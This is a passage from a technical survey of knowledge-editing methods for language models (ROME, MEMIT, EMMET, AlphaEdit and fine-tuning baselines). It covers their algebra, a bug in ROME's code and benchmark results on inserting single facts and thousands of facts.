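The edit moves every output along the same line by a distance proportional to $\rho$, which equals one for the edited key. For the edit to generalise, $\rho$ should be close to one for a reworded question about the subject, and for it to stay local, $\rho$ should be close to zero for a question about someone else. In a plain gradient step, the dot product $k'\cdot k_*$ determines the distance instead. ROME's $\rho$ gives less weight to directions that are prominent in ordinary keys.

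Since every row of $ba^\top$ is a multiple of $a$, a ROME edit also leaves a recognisable pattern in the matrix. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses this pattern to identify edited layers.

### A worked example

Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs and $W$ is the identity, so the layer returns every key unchanged. If ordinary text produces the key $(1,0)$ four times as often as $(0,1)$, then $C = \mathrm{diag}(4,1)$. The new fact has the key $k_* = (1,1)$ and the value $v_* = (3,0)$. The layer currently returns $(1,1)$ for this key, so the edit has to add $(2,-1)$.

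ROME's formula gives $a = C^{-1}k_* = (0.25,\,1)$ and $a\cdot k_* = 1.25$. Dividing $(2,-1)$ by 1.25 gives $b = (1.6,\,-0.8)$, and the change is

$$b\,a^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 0.4 & 1.6\\ -0.2 & -0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

An alternative is to ignore $C$ and take the smallest matrix that does the job, measured by the sum of its squared entries. This is the change that a gradient step straight towards $v_*$ would produce:

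$$\frac{(v_*-Wk_*)\,k_*^\top}{k_*\cdot k_*} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1\\ -0.5 & -0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

| Key | Shift in output under ROME | Shift under the smallest change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $(1,1)$, the new fact | $(2,\,-1)$ | $(2,\,-1)$ |
| $(1,0)$, common | $(0.4,\,-0.2)$ | $(1,\,-0.5)$ |
| $(0,1)$, rare | $(1.6,\,-0.8)$ | $(1,\,-0.5)$ |
| Total squared shift over the five ordinary keys | 4.0 | 6.25 |

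ROME's change and the smallest change both store the fact exactly. ROME's matrix has larger entries, but it disturbs the common key less than half as much. It does this by moving most of the disturbance to the rare key, which it disturbs more than the smallest change does. ROME therefore gives less protection to knowledge that seldom comes up in Wikipedia text.

The total of 4.0 is also the lowest that any exact edit can reach. In general, this minimum is $\lVert v_*-Wk_*\rVert^2 / (k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*)$, so it is larger when the fact's value is far from the current output or its key lies in heavily used directions.

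### MEMIT

ROME's constraint covers one fact. To insert thousands, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, replaced the constraint with a second squared error. Let the columns of $K_1$ be the keys of all the new facts and the columns of $M_1$ their target outputs, and let $R = M_1 - WK_1$ be what the layer still has to add. MEMIT looks for the change $\Delta$ that brings $\Delta K_1$ close to $R$ while keeping $\Delta$ small on ordinary keys. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\Delta\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^\top) = RK_1^\top$, and so

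$$\Delta = R\,K_1^\top\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^\top)^{-1}$$

Here $C_0 = \lambda C$, where $C$ is now the average of $kk^\top$ over ordinary keys. The weight $\lambda$ sets the importance of old associations relative to new ones, and 15,000 is a typical choice. The matrix to invert is the same size whether the update inserts one fact or 10,000.

Unlike ROME, MEMIT does not store new associations exactly. For a single fact, its change is ROME's change multiplied by $s/(1+s)$, where $s = k_*^\top C_0^{-1}k_*$. If $C_0 = \mathrm{diag}(4,1)$ in the worked example, then $s = 1.25$ and the factor is 0.56. The output for the new key moves by $(1.11,\,-0.56)$ instead of $(2,\,-1)$, and the output for the common key moves by $(0.22,\,-0.11)$. A larger $\lambda$ reduces both shifts.

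Facts in a batch also interfere with one another. Two facts about Grete Stern have the same key if both prompts start with her name, and no matrix can map one input to two outputs. Least squares then gives an output between the two, close to their average if $\lambda$ is small.

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Capacity Allocation at the Source*, calculated how much two separately computed updates overlap as matrices when the facts have different keys. The overlap is a product of two factors, one from the keys and one from the inner product of the residuals (the columns of $R$). They therefore added a penalty to the gradient search that pushes most entries of each residual towards zero, so that different facts use different entries. But even if two residuals are orthogonal, the first update can shift the output at the second fact's key, because the size of that shift depends on the keys.

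MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, because Zhu and colleagues had found that smaller weight changes do less harm. In GPT-J these are layers 3 to 8, where causal tracing showed that the MLPs had the strongest role. For each fact, MEMIT uses gradient search to look for a hidden state $z$ at the top layer of this range that would produce the new answer. It then updates the layers in order, starting from the lowest. The first update is meant to close a sixth of the gap between the current hidden state and $z$. The second is meant to close a fifth of what remains, which is another sixth of the original gap if the first update worked as intended, and so on up to layer 8. A change in one layer alters the keys in the layers above, so MEMIT reruns the model after each update to recompute them.

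The gradient search runs separately for every fact, while the formula runs once per layer for the whole batch. In *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024), inserting 10,000 facts into GPT-J took about nine hours, or roughly three seconds per fact, with up to 25 search steps for each.

### EMMET and AlphaEdit

Gupta and colleagues showed that ROME and MEMIT pursue the same objective, which is to preserve the outputs for ordinary keys and memorise the new ones. ROME makes memorisation an equality constraint, and MEMIT makes it a squared error. This leaves an obvious gap, a method with equality constraints for many facts, and they filled it with EMMET:

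$$\Delta_{\text{EMMET}} = R\,(K_1^\top C^{-1}K_1)^{-1}K_1^\top C^{-1}$$

For one fact, this is ROME's update. A standard matrix identity puts MEMIT in the same form:

$$\Delta_{\text{MEMIT}} = R\,(\lambda I + K_1^\top C^{-1}K_1)^{-1}K_1^\top C^{-1}$$

The only difference is the term $\lambda I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. In single edits to one layer, ROME and MEMIT had nearly the same combined scores on 1,000 CounterFact facts: 89.57 and 89.51 on GPT-2 XL, 92.34 for both on GPT-J, and 91.69 and 90.86 on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

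EMMET and MEMIT performed almost identically in batches of up to 10,000 edits and harmed the rest of the model to a similar degree, although Gupta and colleagues had hoped that EMMET's exact constraints would do less damage. Their explanation is that a key averaged over random prefixes is only an approximation, so storing a value exactly at that key has little benefit.

Another, simpler reason is that the EMMET implementation adds 0.1 to the diagonal of $K_1^\top C^{-1}K_1$, because inverting this matrix was numerically unstable. This puts a $\lambda I$ term back into the formula, which makes batched EMMET equivalent to MEMIT with a different weight. That equivalence would also explain why EMMET needed a larger preservation weight than MEMIT to reach the same peak score.

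The same paper separates MEMIT's formula from its practice of spreading updates over several layers. Restricted to one layer, MEMIT handled batches of 1,024 facts in GPT-2 XL, 4,096 in GPT-J and 256 in Llama 2. For larger batches, spreading the updates improved the results in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J but not in Llama 2.

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, made preservation the strict requirement instead. Let $K_0$ hold the keys to preserve, and let $P$ be the projection onto the directions that none of those keys use (the null space of $K_0K_0^\top$). Any change of the form $\Delta P$ then satisfies $\Delta P K_0 = 0$, so it leaves the outputs for all preserved keys as they were. With the preservation term no longer needed, the update is

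$$\Delta_{\text{AlphaEdit}} = R\,K_1^\top P\,(K_pK_p^\top P + K_1K_1^\top P + I)^{-1}$$

where $K_p$ holds the keys of earlier edits and $I$ comes from a penalty on the size of the change.

Suppose ordinary text in the worked example produced only the key $(1,0)$. The unused direction is then $(0,1)$, so the edit can act only through the second input. The output for $(1,0)$ doesn't change, and because of the size penalty, the output for the new key moves by half the requested amount, $(1,\,-0.5)$. But with $C = \mathrm{diag}(4,1)$, ordinary keys use both directions, so $P$ is zero and AlphaEdit can't store anything.

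Real layers resemble the second case. ROME and EMMET need $C$ to be invertible, and Gupta and colleagues report that it always is in practice. An invertible matrix has no null space, so Fang and colleagues treat every eigenvalue below 0.01 as zero, and $P$ projects onto directions that preserved keys use only slightly. Their proof that preserved outputs stay the same assumes a true null space, so it holds only approximately for the method as they ran it. With this threshold, the total squared shift in the preserved outputs is at most 0.01 times the sum of the squared entries of the weight change. The protection also covers only the 100,000 keys in the sample.

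*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) places all these methods on one scale by giving separate weights to the new facts and the preserved keys. The solution approaches that of ROME and EMMET as the weight on new facts goes to infinity, and AlphaEdit's as the weight on preserved keys does. Because existing sequential versions eventually break the model, the paper also derives a one-at-a-time update that gives the same matrix as a single batch. Its main correction subtracts what earlier edits already contribute at the new key.

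### The inconsistent keys in ROME's code

For about two years, the standard ROME program did not compute the formula in the ROME paper. Some single edits made GPT-2 XL or GPT-J produce nonsense on every prompt, typically one word over and over. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, found nothing in the mathematics to explain this and turned to the code. It used the averaged key $k_*$ in some places and the key of the plain prompt without a prefix, $k_o$, in others:

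$$\Delta_{\text{code}} = \frac{(v_* - Wk_o)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)\cdot k_o}$$

The denominator in the correct formula, $k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*$, is always positive. The denominator in the code combines two different keys, so it can be close to zero, which makes the change very large. If the plain key in the worked example is $(1,\,-0.2)$ and the averaged key is still $(1,1)$, the denominator falls from 1.25 to 0.05, and the output for the common key shifts by $(10,\,1)$ instead of $(0.4,\,-0.2)$. The fact is still stored exactly at the plain key, so a reliability test at this layer would not detect the problem.

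Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, independently found the same fault and identified which facts trigger it. The denominator averaged 9.60 for normal edits to GPT-2 XL and 0.04 for those that broke it. In nearly all the harmful cases on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the subject was a single token at the very start of the prompt. The first token has no earlier text to attend to, and in these models its key is very different from the keys of later tokens. Adding a prefix moves the subject out of first position, so the averaged key differs greatly from the plain key. Llama 2 normally avoids the problem because its tokeniser puts a special token before every text. Yang and colleagues could not explain why it still collapsed on 21 CounterFact records whose subjects end in a full stop.

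The fix is to use one kind of key throughout. Gupta and colleagues call the version with averaged keys r-ROME. Over 5,000 single edits to GPT-J, r-ROME raised the combined score from 89.32 to 92.22, and a version with plain keys throughout reached 91.42. On GPT-2 XL, the two fixed versions scored 89.18 and 87.15, slightly below the original code's 89.35. The fault barely affects averages over single edits because only a few facts trigger it, but one such fact in a sequence of edits ruins the model for all the others.

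The repair stops the collapse but doesn't make the difficult edits work. Yang and colleagues measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. The worst single edit to GPT-2 XL had raised perplexity from 69 to about 26,000, but with consistent averaged keys the maximum was 71. The repaired method had an efficacy of only 5.19% on the facts that used to cause collapse, because it stored each fact at the averaged key, while the test prompt produced the very different key of a first token. When they put a random prefix before the test prompts, efficacy rose to 100%, although generalisation reached only 16.88%.

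### What the algebra guarantees

ROME's formula guarantees that one layer returns $v_*$ when its input is exactly $k_*$. MEMIT approximates this for many keys at once, and AlphaEdit also limits the change for a sample of preserved keys. Whether the model gives the right answer depends on the rest of the network.

The edit can fail even on the prompt used to make it, because the gradient search can run out of steps before the new object becomes likely. A reworded question puts other words before the subject, so its key differs from $k_*$ and $\rho$ is no longer exactly one. Later layers also process the value in the context of a question the search never used. If the question refers to Stern only as "the photographer", the edited key may not occur at all.

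Other facts about the subject are at risk because every question that starts with Stern's name has nearly the same key. Nearly the whole change therefore applies to each of these questions, including those about her birthplace or her work. The KL term protects against this on only one prompt, "Grete Stern is a". After Meng and colleagues used ROME to make Microsoft the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, GPT-2 XL described the game in one sample as a long-standing standard for Microsoft Office.

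The least-squares objective measures disturbance at the output of the edited layer and weights every direction of that output equally, so it does not account for which small shifts the later layers would amplify. Proofs about several edited layers have the same limitation. The guarantee by Liu and colleagues that their sequential update matches a batch update covers a single layer, or layers with independent targets, but not MEMIT's usual procedure, where each update changes the keys of the next layer.

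None of the equations includes the fact's consequences. An edit at Stern's key adds no association at the key for "Horacio Coppola", and Meng and colleagues note that storing a fact in both directions takes two edits. Some consequences still follow. After they edited GPT-2 XL to place Liberty Island in Scotland, the model wrote that the island's surroundings include Loch Lomond. The search had only made "Scotland" more likely after one prompt, and the link to the lake came from associations with Scotland already stored in the model.

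## Tests that insert one fact at a time

Inserting one fact at a time is the easiest setting for every method, because edits can't interfere with one another. Early single-edit results gave fine-tuning a reputation as a weak baseline, but the gap between fine-tuning and ROME looks much smaller in later tests, which used better training data and stricter scoring.

### ROME against localised fine-tuning

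In 2022, Meng and colleagues compared ROME with fine-tuning a single layer, both without constraints and with a limit on how much each weight could change (FT-L).

On 10,000 ZsRE facts in GPT-2 XL, unconstrained fine-tuning did nearly as well as ROME. Its reliability was 99.6% and its generalisation 82.1%, against 99.8% and 88.1% for ROME. FT-L, a constrained form of fine-tuning, had 92.3% reliability but only 47.2% generalisation.

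The methods differed more clearly on CounterFact because its locality prompts are about neighbours of the subject. Meng and colleagues used 7,500 records for GPT-2 XL and 2,000 for GPT-J. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the other three columns, and all values are percentages.

| Model | Method | Reliability | Generalisation | Locality | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 XL | Unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
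| GPT-2 XL | Unconstrained fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| GPT-2 XL | FT-L | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |
| GPT-J | Unedited | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 | 23.6 |
| GPT-J | Unconstrained fine-tuning | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 | 25.5 |
| GPT-J | FT-L | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 | 68.7 |
| GPT-J | ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 | 91.5 |

Unconstrained fine-tuning inserted every fact but also changed the answers about neighbouring subjects, and GPT-J got nearly 90% of those prompts wrong. FT-L left most of those answers alone, but the model still rated the old object as more likely on more than half of the reworded prompts. Only ROME scored well on both the reworded prompts and the prompts about neighbouring subjects.

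Meng and colleagues illustrate this with the false fact that Pierre Curie worked in medicine. After a ROME edit, GPT-2 XL wrote that Curie collaborated with "a fellow physician", Joseph Lister, and it still described the physicist Robert Millikan as working in astronomy. After an FT-L edit, the model wrote in one continuation that Curie helped to develop vaccines and in another that he discovered radium. After unconstrained fine-tuning, it described Curie as a friend of Louis Pasteur, but it also wrote that Millikan studied the human mind.

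Fifteen volunteers compared texts from ROME and FT-L for 50 inserted facts. They judged ROME's text more consistent with the new fact 1.8 times as often as FT-L's, but found it somewhat less fluent.

The comparison favoured ROME. Its random openings helped it on CounterFact's noisy prompts, and its formula protected other associations. The fine-tuning baselines were trained on one sentence, and nothing in their loss rewarded generalisation. The results therefore show that ROME beats fine-tuning on a single sentence, but not that it beats fine-tuning in general. Meng and colleagues presented ROME as a tool for studying how models store facts, not as a practical way to train them.

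### Fine-tuning with paraphrases and other facts

Gangadhar and Stratos added training data that fine-tuning had previously lacked. In their main experiment, they used LoRA to insert 10,000 facts into GPT-J at once. They trained the model to predict only the answer instead of the whole sentence. For each fact, they added 15 "pseudo-paraphrases" (the same prompt with random generated text in front) and 20 unedited facts. Training on the resulting 360,000 examples took 2 to 2.5 hours on eight GPUs.

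They introduced the changes one after another. On CounterFact, the results (in %) were:

| Training | Reliability | Generalisation | Locality | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole sentence | 79.6 | 58.5 | 36.8 | 52.8 |
| Answer only | 97.1 | 62.1 | 34.7 | 54.3 |
| Answer only, with paraphrases | 100.0 | 92.5 | 38.0 | 63.7 |
| Answer only, with paraphrases and random facts | 98.8 | 93.6 | 72.0 | 86.5 |
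| MEMIT, for comparison | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 85.8 |

The paraphrases raised generalisation by 30 points, and the random facts raised locality by 34. Training on the answer alone mostly helped reliability here, but on ZsRE it raised locality from 21.4% to 32.9%. The full recipe reached a combined score of 62.0 on ZsRE, compared with 50.8 for MEMIT.

Two of these gains are less impressive than they look. The paraphrases resemble CounterFact's own generalisation prompts, so the 93.6% score is weak evidence that the model can handle real rewordings. On ZsRE, where locality is measured by correct answers, the full recipe raised it from the unedited model's 27.0% to 35.6%. Protecting old knowledge could not by itself raise the score, but thousands of training questions in the same format probably taught GPT-J how to answer such questions.

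The recipe also damaged the model's writing. Fluency, a measure that falls when text becomes repetitive, dropped from 622 to 352 on CounterFact, while it was 620 with MEMIT. Adding a loss on ordinary Wikipedia text to the recipe raised fluency to 609 and lowered the combined score only slightly, to 84.8.

LoRA did not cause the good scores. When Gangadhar and Stratos repeated the experiment on GPT-2 XL without LoRA, generalisation rose from 86.5% to 91.2% and locality stayed the same. A contrastive loss that explicitly favoured the new object over the old one did not help either.

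For single edits to GPT-2 XL, the training examples included the 15 facts most similar to the edited one instead of random facts. Each edit took about 1.4 seconds. The method's combined score was 51.4 on ZsRE, above ROME's 47.9, and 83.1 on CounterFact, below ROME's 89.2 but far above the original fine-tuning baseline's 65.1. That baseline had already trained on the answer alone, so the improvement must come from the added examples or from training different weights.

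### Facts that the model had verifiably wrong

A high score after an edit is only informative if the score before it was low. Huang and colleagues checked this for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on three datasets that editing papers often use (accuracy in %):

| Method | WikiData-recent | ZsRE | WikiBio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited | 47.40 | 37.49 | 61.35 |
| ROME | 97.37 | 96.86 | 95.91 |
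| MEMIT | 97.10 | 95.86 | 94.68 |
| FT-M | 100.00 | 99.98 | 100.00 |
| LoRA | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |

The unedited model already scored 37% to 61%, so a large part of the final accuracy did not come from editing. Some of that starting score may be partial credit for wrong answers, since this style of evaluation usually counts matching tokens under teacher forcing. Every method tested except FT-L scored near the ceiling, so it is also hard to tell from these datasets which of the others is best.

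Huang and colleagues built HalluEditBench from facts that the tested models had got wrong. They collected 143,557 triples from Wikidata and removed those with more than one right answer. They then asked Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion parameters about the remaining facts, kept the ones each model answered wrongly, and sampled about 2,000 per model, so reliability before editing is zero. For example, Llama 3 gave the wrong name for the highest point of Trinidad and Tobago, and the edit had to make it answer "El Cerro del Aripo".

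Reliability fell sharply for some methods. FT-M, which had scored almost 100% on the older datasets, scored only about 60% on Llama 2 and Mistral, and MEMIT dropped by a similar amount. Among methods that change weights, the usual order from worst to best was FT-L, FT-M, MEMIT, ROME and LoRA. GRACE and placing the fact in the prompt, which both leave the weights unchanged, did better still.

Generalisation was much worse than reliability. The test included a rewording, two yes-or-no questions, a multiple-choice question and a reversed question ("Which country has El Cerro del Aripo as its highest point?"). Every weight-changing method did only slightly better than the unedited model or did worse, and LoRA did worse on some question types. The unedited models answered some of these questions correctly, though they had failed the original one. Evidently a model can contain a fact but fail to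 produce it in response to one wording. Editing such a fact corrects the model's response to a prompt more than it adds knowledge.

On portability, most methods that change weights scored below the unedited model.

The locality questions are harder than those in ZsRE because they are about the edited subject itself. One example is a question about the capital of Trinidad and Tobago after an edit to another fact about the country. On Llama 3 and Mistral, ROME, MEMIT, LoRA and FT-L each kept fewer than 40% of these answers unchanged. FT-M had the best locality on Llama 2 and Mistral, with about 80% on Mistral. ROME's mathematics predicts its low score on questions about the edited subject.

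The fifth measure, robustness, tests whether the model keeps affirming the new fact when challenged. The evaluator tells the model that its answer was wrong, asks whether El Cerro del Aripo is the highest point, and repeats this for up to ten turns. On Llama 2, agreement with the inserted facts fell quickly for every method. On Llama 3 and Mistral, it stayed almost constant after edits by ROME, MEMIT and FT-M, but LoRA edits were less stable. Because the right answer is always "Yes", a model that had only become more inclined to say yes would also look robust.

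### Scoring complete answers

Huang and colleagues suggest that the older datasets made editing look better than it was because they contained facts the models already knew, but that can't be the whole explanation. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang and colleagues also used only questions that the model had answered wrongly, and FT-M still had 100% reliability on all three models under the older scoring method. Its score fell only when they changed the scoring method.

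"The Mirage of Model Editing" tested six methods (FT-M, ROME, MEMIT, MEND, GRACE and WISE) on Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b and Llama-3-8b. It left out MEND on Llama-3-8b because MEND doesn't work with Llama 3, and it used the repaired version of ROME, which has consistent keys. It inserted each fact into a fresh copy of the model, using between 10,213 and 12,715 QAEdit facts per model. When the models generated their answers freely, average reliability fell from 95.6% to 38.9% on QAEdit, from 95.6% to 43.8% on ZsRE and from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact. Because reliability also fell sharply on the other two datasets, the real-world questions in QAEdit account for little of the drop.

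GRACE and WISE pull these averages down. On QAEdit, GRACE never exceeded 2% and WISE never exceeded 22%. FT-M, ROME and MEMIT alone fell from an average of 95% to 59%. Their QAEdit results (in %) were:

| Model | Method | Reliability, older scoring | Reliability, free generation | Generalisation, free generation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | FT-M | 100.0 | 61.1 | 56.0 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | ROME | 95.5 | 58.5 | 41.1 |
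| Llama-2-7b-chat | MEMIT | 92.9 | 55.2 | 45.0 |
| Mistral-7b | FT-M | 100.0 | 56.2 | 50.3 |
| Mistral-7b | ROME | 84.5 | 55.5 | 43.5 |
| Mistral-7b | MEMIT | 85.0 | 56.3 | 48.5 |
| Llama-3-8b | FT-M | 100.0 | 56.0 | 57.6 |
| Llama-3-8b | ROME | 98.7 | 69.1 | 57.0 |
| Llama-3-8b | MEMIT | 96.7 | 64.9 | 56.6 |

FT-M has slightly higher reliability than the other two methods on Llama 2, all three are within a point of one another on Mistral, and ROME has the highest reliability on Llama 3. FT-M has the highest generalisation on all three models, though by a very small margin on Llama 3. ROME scores 12 to 17 points lower when the question is reworded, while FT-M scores at most 6 points lower. One likely reason for ROME's larger drop is that rewording changes the text before the subject, which changes the key ROME depends on. On ZsRE, ROME's reliability was 11 to 18 points higher than FT-M's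 on every model.

More recent results for ROME are no better. Ren and colleagues reported in 2026 that its reliability was 57%, 68% and 30% in three single-edit comparisons.

### The four changes in scoring

Yang and colleagues then varied the parts of the evaluation separately, using Llama 3 and 3,000 random QAEdit questions. Arranged so that each row keeps the changes from the rows above it, their reliability figures (in %) are:

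| Evaluation | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older scoring | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 |
| With an instruction before the question | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 |
| With free generation instead of teacher forcing | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 |
| With a language model as judge | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 |
| With a natural stopping point | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 |

The instruction is only "Please answer the question:", with the labels "Q:" and "A:". Such an instruction usually helps the original Llama 3, but it hurt all the edited models, presumably because the edits partly depended on the exact prompt. GRACE fell the most, from 99.8% to 41.2%. This sensitivity to the prompt probably explains much of the contrast with HalluEditBench, where GRACE came first on a test that repeated the editing question.

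Switching from teacher forcing to free generation lowers scores more when the prompt has changed. On the bare question, FT-M stayed at 100% and ROME lost less than two points. With the instruction added, FT-M lost nearly 14 points and ROME lost 8. A less familiar prompt makes the model more likely to get the first word wrong and then make further errors because of it.

GPT-4o-mini judged each answer as a whole, replacing the earlier score based on the share of matching tokens. This change removed partial credit for partly correct names and lowered scores by 5 to 8 points.

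The largest drop, 17 to 23 points, came from changing where the model's output stops. In the earlier rows, the evaluator cut off the output at the length of the target. In this row, the output ran to a natural stopping point, such as a full stop or a new line, and the judge saw everything the model wrote. For example, one question asks when April Fools' Day ends at noon, and the target is "April 1st". The edited model wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". The first two words match the target, but the rest makes the answer wrong.

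Without the instruction, stopping was a far bigger problem. FT-M fell from 100% to 20.2%, ROME from 95.4% to 47.8% and MEMIT from 88.6% to 46.1%. With FT-M, the model had learned every answer but seldom learned to stop after it. The missing end-of-text marker would explain this, and it is not a flaw inherent to fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues argue in a later paper that flaws in existing implementations account for fine-tuning's weak reputation.

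How much the running on matters depends on what the model is used for. The judge is instructed to mark a correct answer wrong if the model repeats it several times, although a reader would still learn the right name from it. The fourth row, 70% to 78%, is therefore a better estimate of how often the edited model begins with the right answer, and the last row shows how often it gives the right answer without running on.

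The *Mirage* results are also inconsistent. The last row uses the same four settings as the main experiment on Llama 3, but ROME scores 69.1% in the main experiment and 55.6% in the last row, and MEMIT scores 64.9% and 52.9%. FT-M differs by only three points. Sampling 3,000 questions at random would almost never produce gaps of 12 or 13 points, so some other setting probably differed. ROME leads FT-M by 13 points in the main experiment but only 3 in the last row, so it is hard to say which is better on this model.

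Researchers still score edits with teacher forcing and partial credit, for example in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026). A method can get a nearly perfect score this way even when the edited model answers four out of ten of a user's questions incorrectly.

### Side effects of a single edit

Yang and colleagues conclude that one edit generally does little harm. On QAEdit's locality questions, which are unrelated to the edited fact, ROME scored 92% to 96% and MEMIT 88% to 94% with free generation. FT-M was less consistent, scoring 94% on Mistral, 85% on Llama 2 and 61% on Llama 3.

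The difference is larger on CounterFact's questions about neighbours, where FT-M's locality on Llama 3 was 13.8% and ROME's was 84.5%. Meng and colleagues found the same weakness in unconstrained fine-tuning on GPT-J. FT-M trains only on the new fact, without the unedited facts that Gangadhar and Stratos mixed in, so its low locality doesn't show that fine-tuning must change answers about neighbours.

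Side effects look larger when the test questions are closer to the edit. ROME looks almost harmless on random questions and still does well on questions about neighbouring subjects, but in HalluEditBench it changes most answers about the edited subject.

Full fine-tuning on one fact can do much more harm. In *Learning to Edit*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained all the weights of Llama 2 on each fact. Averaged over four datasets, reliability was 47.6% and locality was 4.4%, compared with 90.0% and 51.4% for ROME. A model trained on a single fact should be able to repeat it, so the low reliability suggests that the training settings damaged the model, perhaps because the learning rate was too high. The result is therefore a poor estimate of what careful full fine-tuning could do.

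Edits could still be unsafe to accumulate even with a perfect locality score. In the *Mirage* paper, every method except FT-M was close to unusable after 1,000 sequential edits.

### Where LoRA has been tested

Neither the original ROME comparison nor the *Mirage* experiments included LoRA. HalluEditBench did, and found that LoRA had the highest reliability of the weight-changing methods, but weak generalisation and, on two of the three models, locality below 40%. No test covered here inserts single facts with LoRA and applies all four of the *Mirage* scoring changes, so there is no comparable LoRA figure for the Llama 3 results of FT-M (56%), ROME (69%) and MEMIT (65%).

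Hewitt and colleagues found LoRA better than full fine-tuning and MEMIT in tests that used a harder form of generalisation. The model trained on one plain sentence per fact, such as "The capital of Mauritius is Port Louis", and then had to assign the capital at least 20% probability at the end of a paragraph about the country. But each model learned between 20 and 1,000 examples together, so these were not single edits.

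In *How Well Can Knowledge Edit Methods Edit Perplexing Knowledge?*, Ge, Rudzicz and Zhu (2024) compared localised fine-tuning, LoRA, ROME and MEMIT on three older GPT models to test whether a fact is harder to insert when the model gives it a lower probability. Across facts, they correlated the negative log-probability of the new object before the edit with its value after the edit. A positive correlation means that facts that were less likely than others before the edit tended to be less likely afterwards too.

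The main test used 198 false statements about categories, ranging from mild ones, such as that a British Shorthair is a kind of dog, to more radical ones, such as that a cat is a kind of plant. On GPT-2 XL, the correlation was 0.86 for both fine-tuning and LoRA, 0.38 for MEMIT and 0.15 for ROME. On GPT-J, it was 0.45 for fine-tuning and 0.76 for LoRA, but close to zero for ROME and MEMIT. So LoRA's success depended heavily on what the model had already learned, while ROME could insert an absurd category almost as easily as a plausible one.

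This contrast did not hold for 2,000 CounterFact statements, where LoRA's correlations were between 0.20 and 0.32, and the highest correlation on GPT-2 XL was MEMIT's, at 0.49. A correlation also doesn't show which method inserts more facts, since a method that fails equally on every fact would have a correlation near zero.

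## Tests that insert thousands of facts

A method that inserts one fact cleanly can fail on a thousand, because all the edits share the same weights. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues built MEMIT for this case, and in 2022 they tested it by inserting up to 10,000 CounterFact statements into GPT-J in a single batch. At 10,000 facts, its reliability was 98.9%. ROME has no batch form, so they applied it once per fact. Its reliability, generalisation and locality all ended near 50%, about what a model would score by choosing at random between the old and new objects.

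Applying MEMIT repeatedly damages a model much more than applying it once. In *Model Editing at Scale Leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) made long sequences of edits with ROME and MEMIT. At first the model slowly lost earlier edits and got worse at other tasks. Then a single further edit made it unusable. The inconsistent keys in ROME's code explain many of these sudden collapses, but fixing them did not make long sequences of edits safe.

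### A thousand single edits

In the *Mirage* paper, Yang and colleagues inserted 1,000 QAEdit facts one at a time into the same model, using the repaired ROME. They chose facts that all three unedited models had got wrong. With free generation and a language model as judge, the results (in %) were:

| Method | Reliability, Llama-2-7b-chat | Reliability, Mistral-7b | Reliability, Llama-3-8b | Locality, Llama-2-7b-chat | Locality, Mistral-7b | Locality, Llama-3-8b |
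| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FT-M | 53.1 | 45.4 | 22.9 | 7.2 | 20.4 | 0.4 |
| ROME | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| MEMIT | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| WISE | 19.5 | 6.0 | 7.2 | 18.4 | 0.3 | 10.4 |
| GRACE | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

FT-M averaged 40.5% reliability, while the other methods averaged below 3%. Yang and colleagues give 9.3% as the average for the other methods, but that number includes FT-M.

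After the edits by ROME and MEMIT, the models had stopped working. Even under the older scoring, which uses teacher forcing and gives partial credit, ROME never exceeded 11.4% and MEMIT never exceeded 5.8%, so strict scoring doesn't explain their failure. FT-M, by contrast, still scored 92.5% to 97.3% under the older scoring. With free generation, it had scored 56% to 61% on single edits, and the long sequence of edits lowered its score by about 8 points on Llama 2, 11 on Mistral and 33 on Llama 3.

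FT-M still had very poor locality. After editing, Llama 3 gave the new answer for a quarter of the inserted facts but kept only 0.4% of its answers to unrelated questions. GRACE left the original weights unchanged and preserved all the old answers, but it hardly ever produced a new one.

To see when the facts disappeared, Yang and colleagues used MEMIT to insert 100 facts in five batches of 20 and retested every earlier batch after each update. The first batch started with high reliability but lost most of it as later batches were added. Later batches were also less reliable immediately after insertion.

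Tests on Llama 3 also varied the number of facts per update, up to the most that an 80 GB GPU could handle (80 for FT-M and 1,000 for MEMIT). MEMIT did best with all the facts in one batch and got sharply worse as the batches shrank, while FT-M did best with one fact at a time. No setting reached 30% reliability on 1,000 facts.

### Training in turn or in repeated passes

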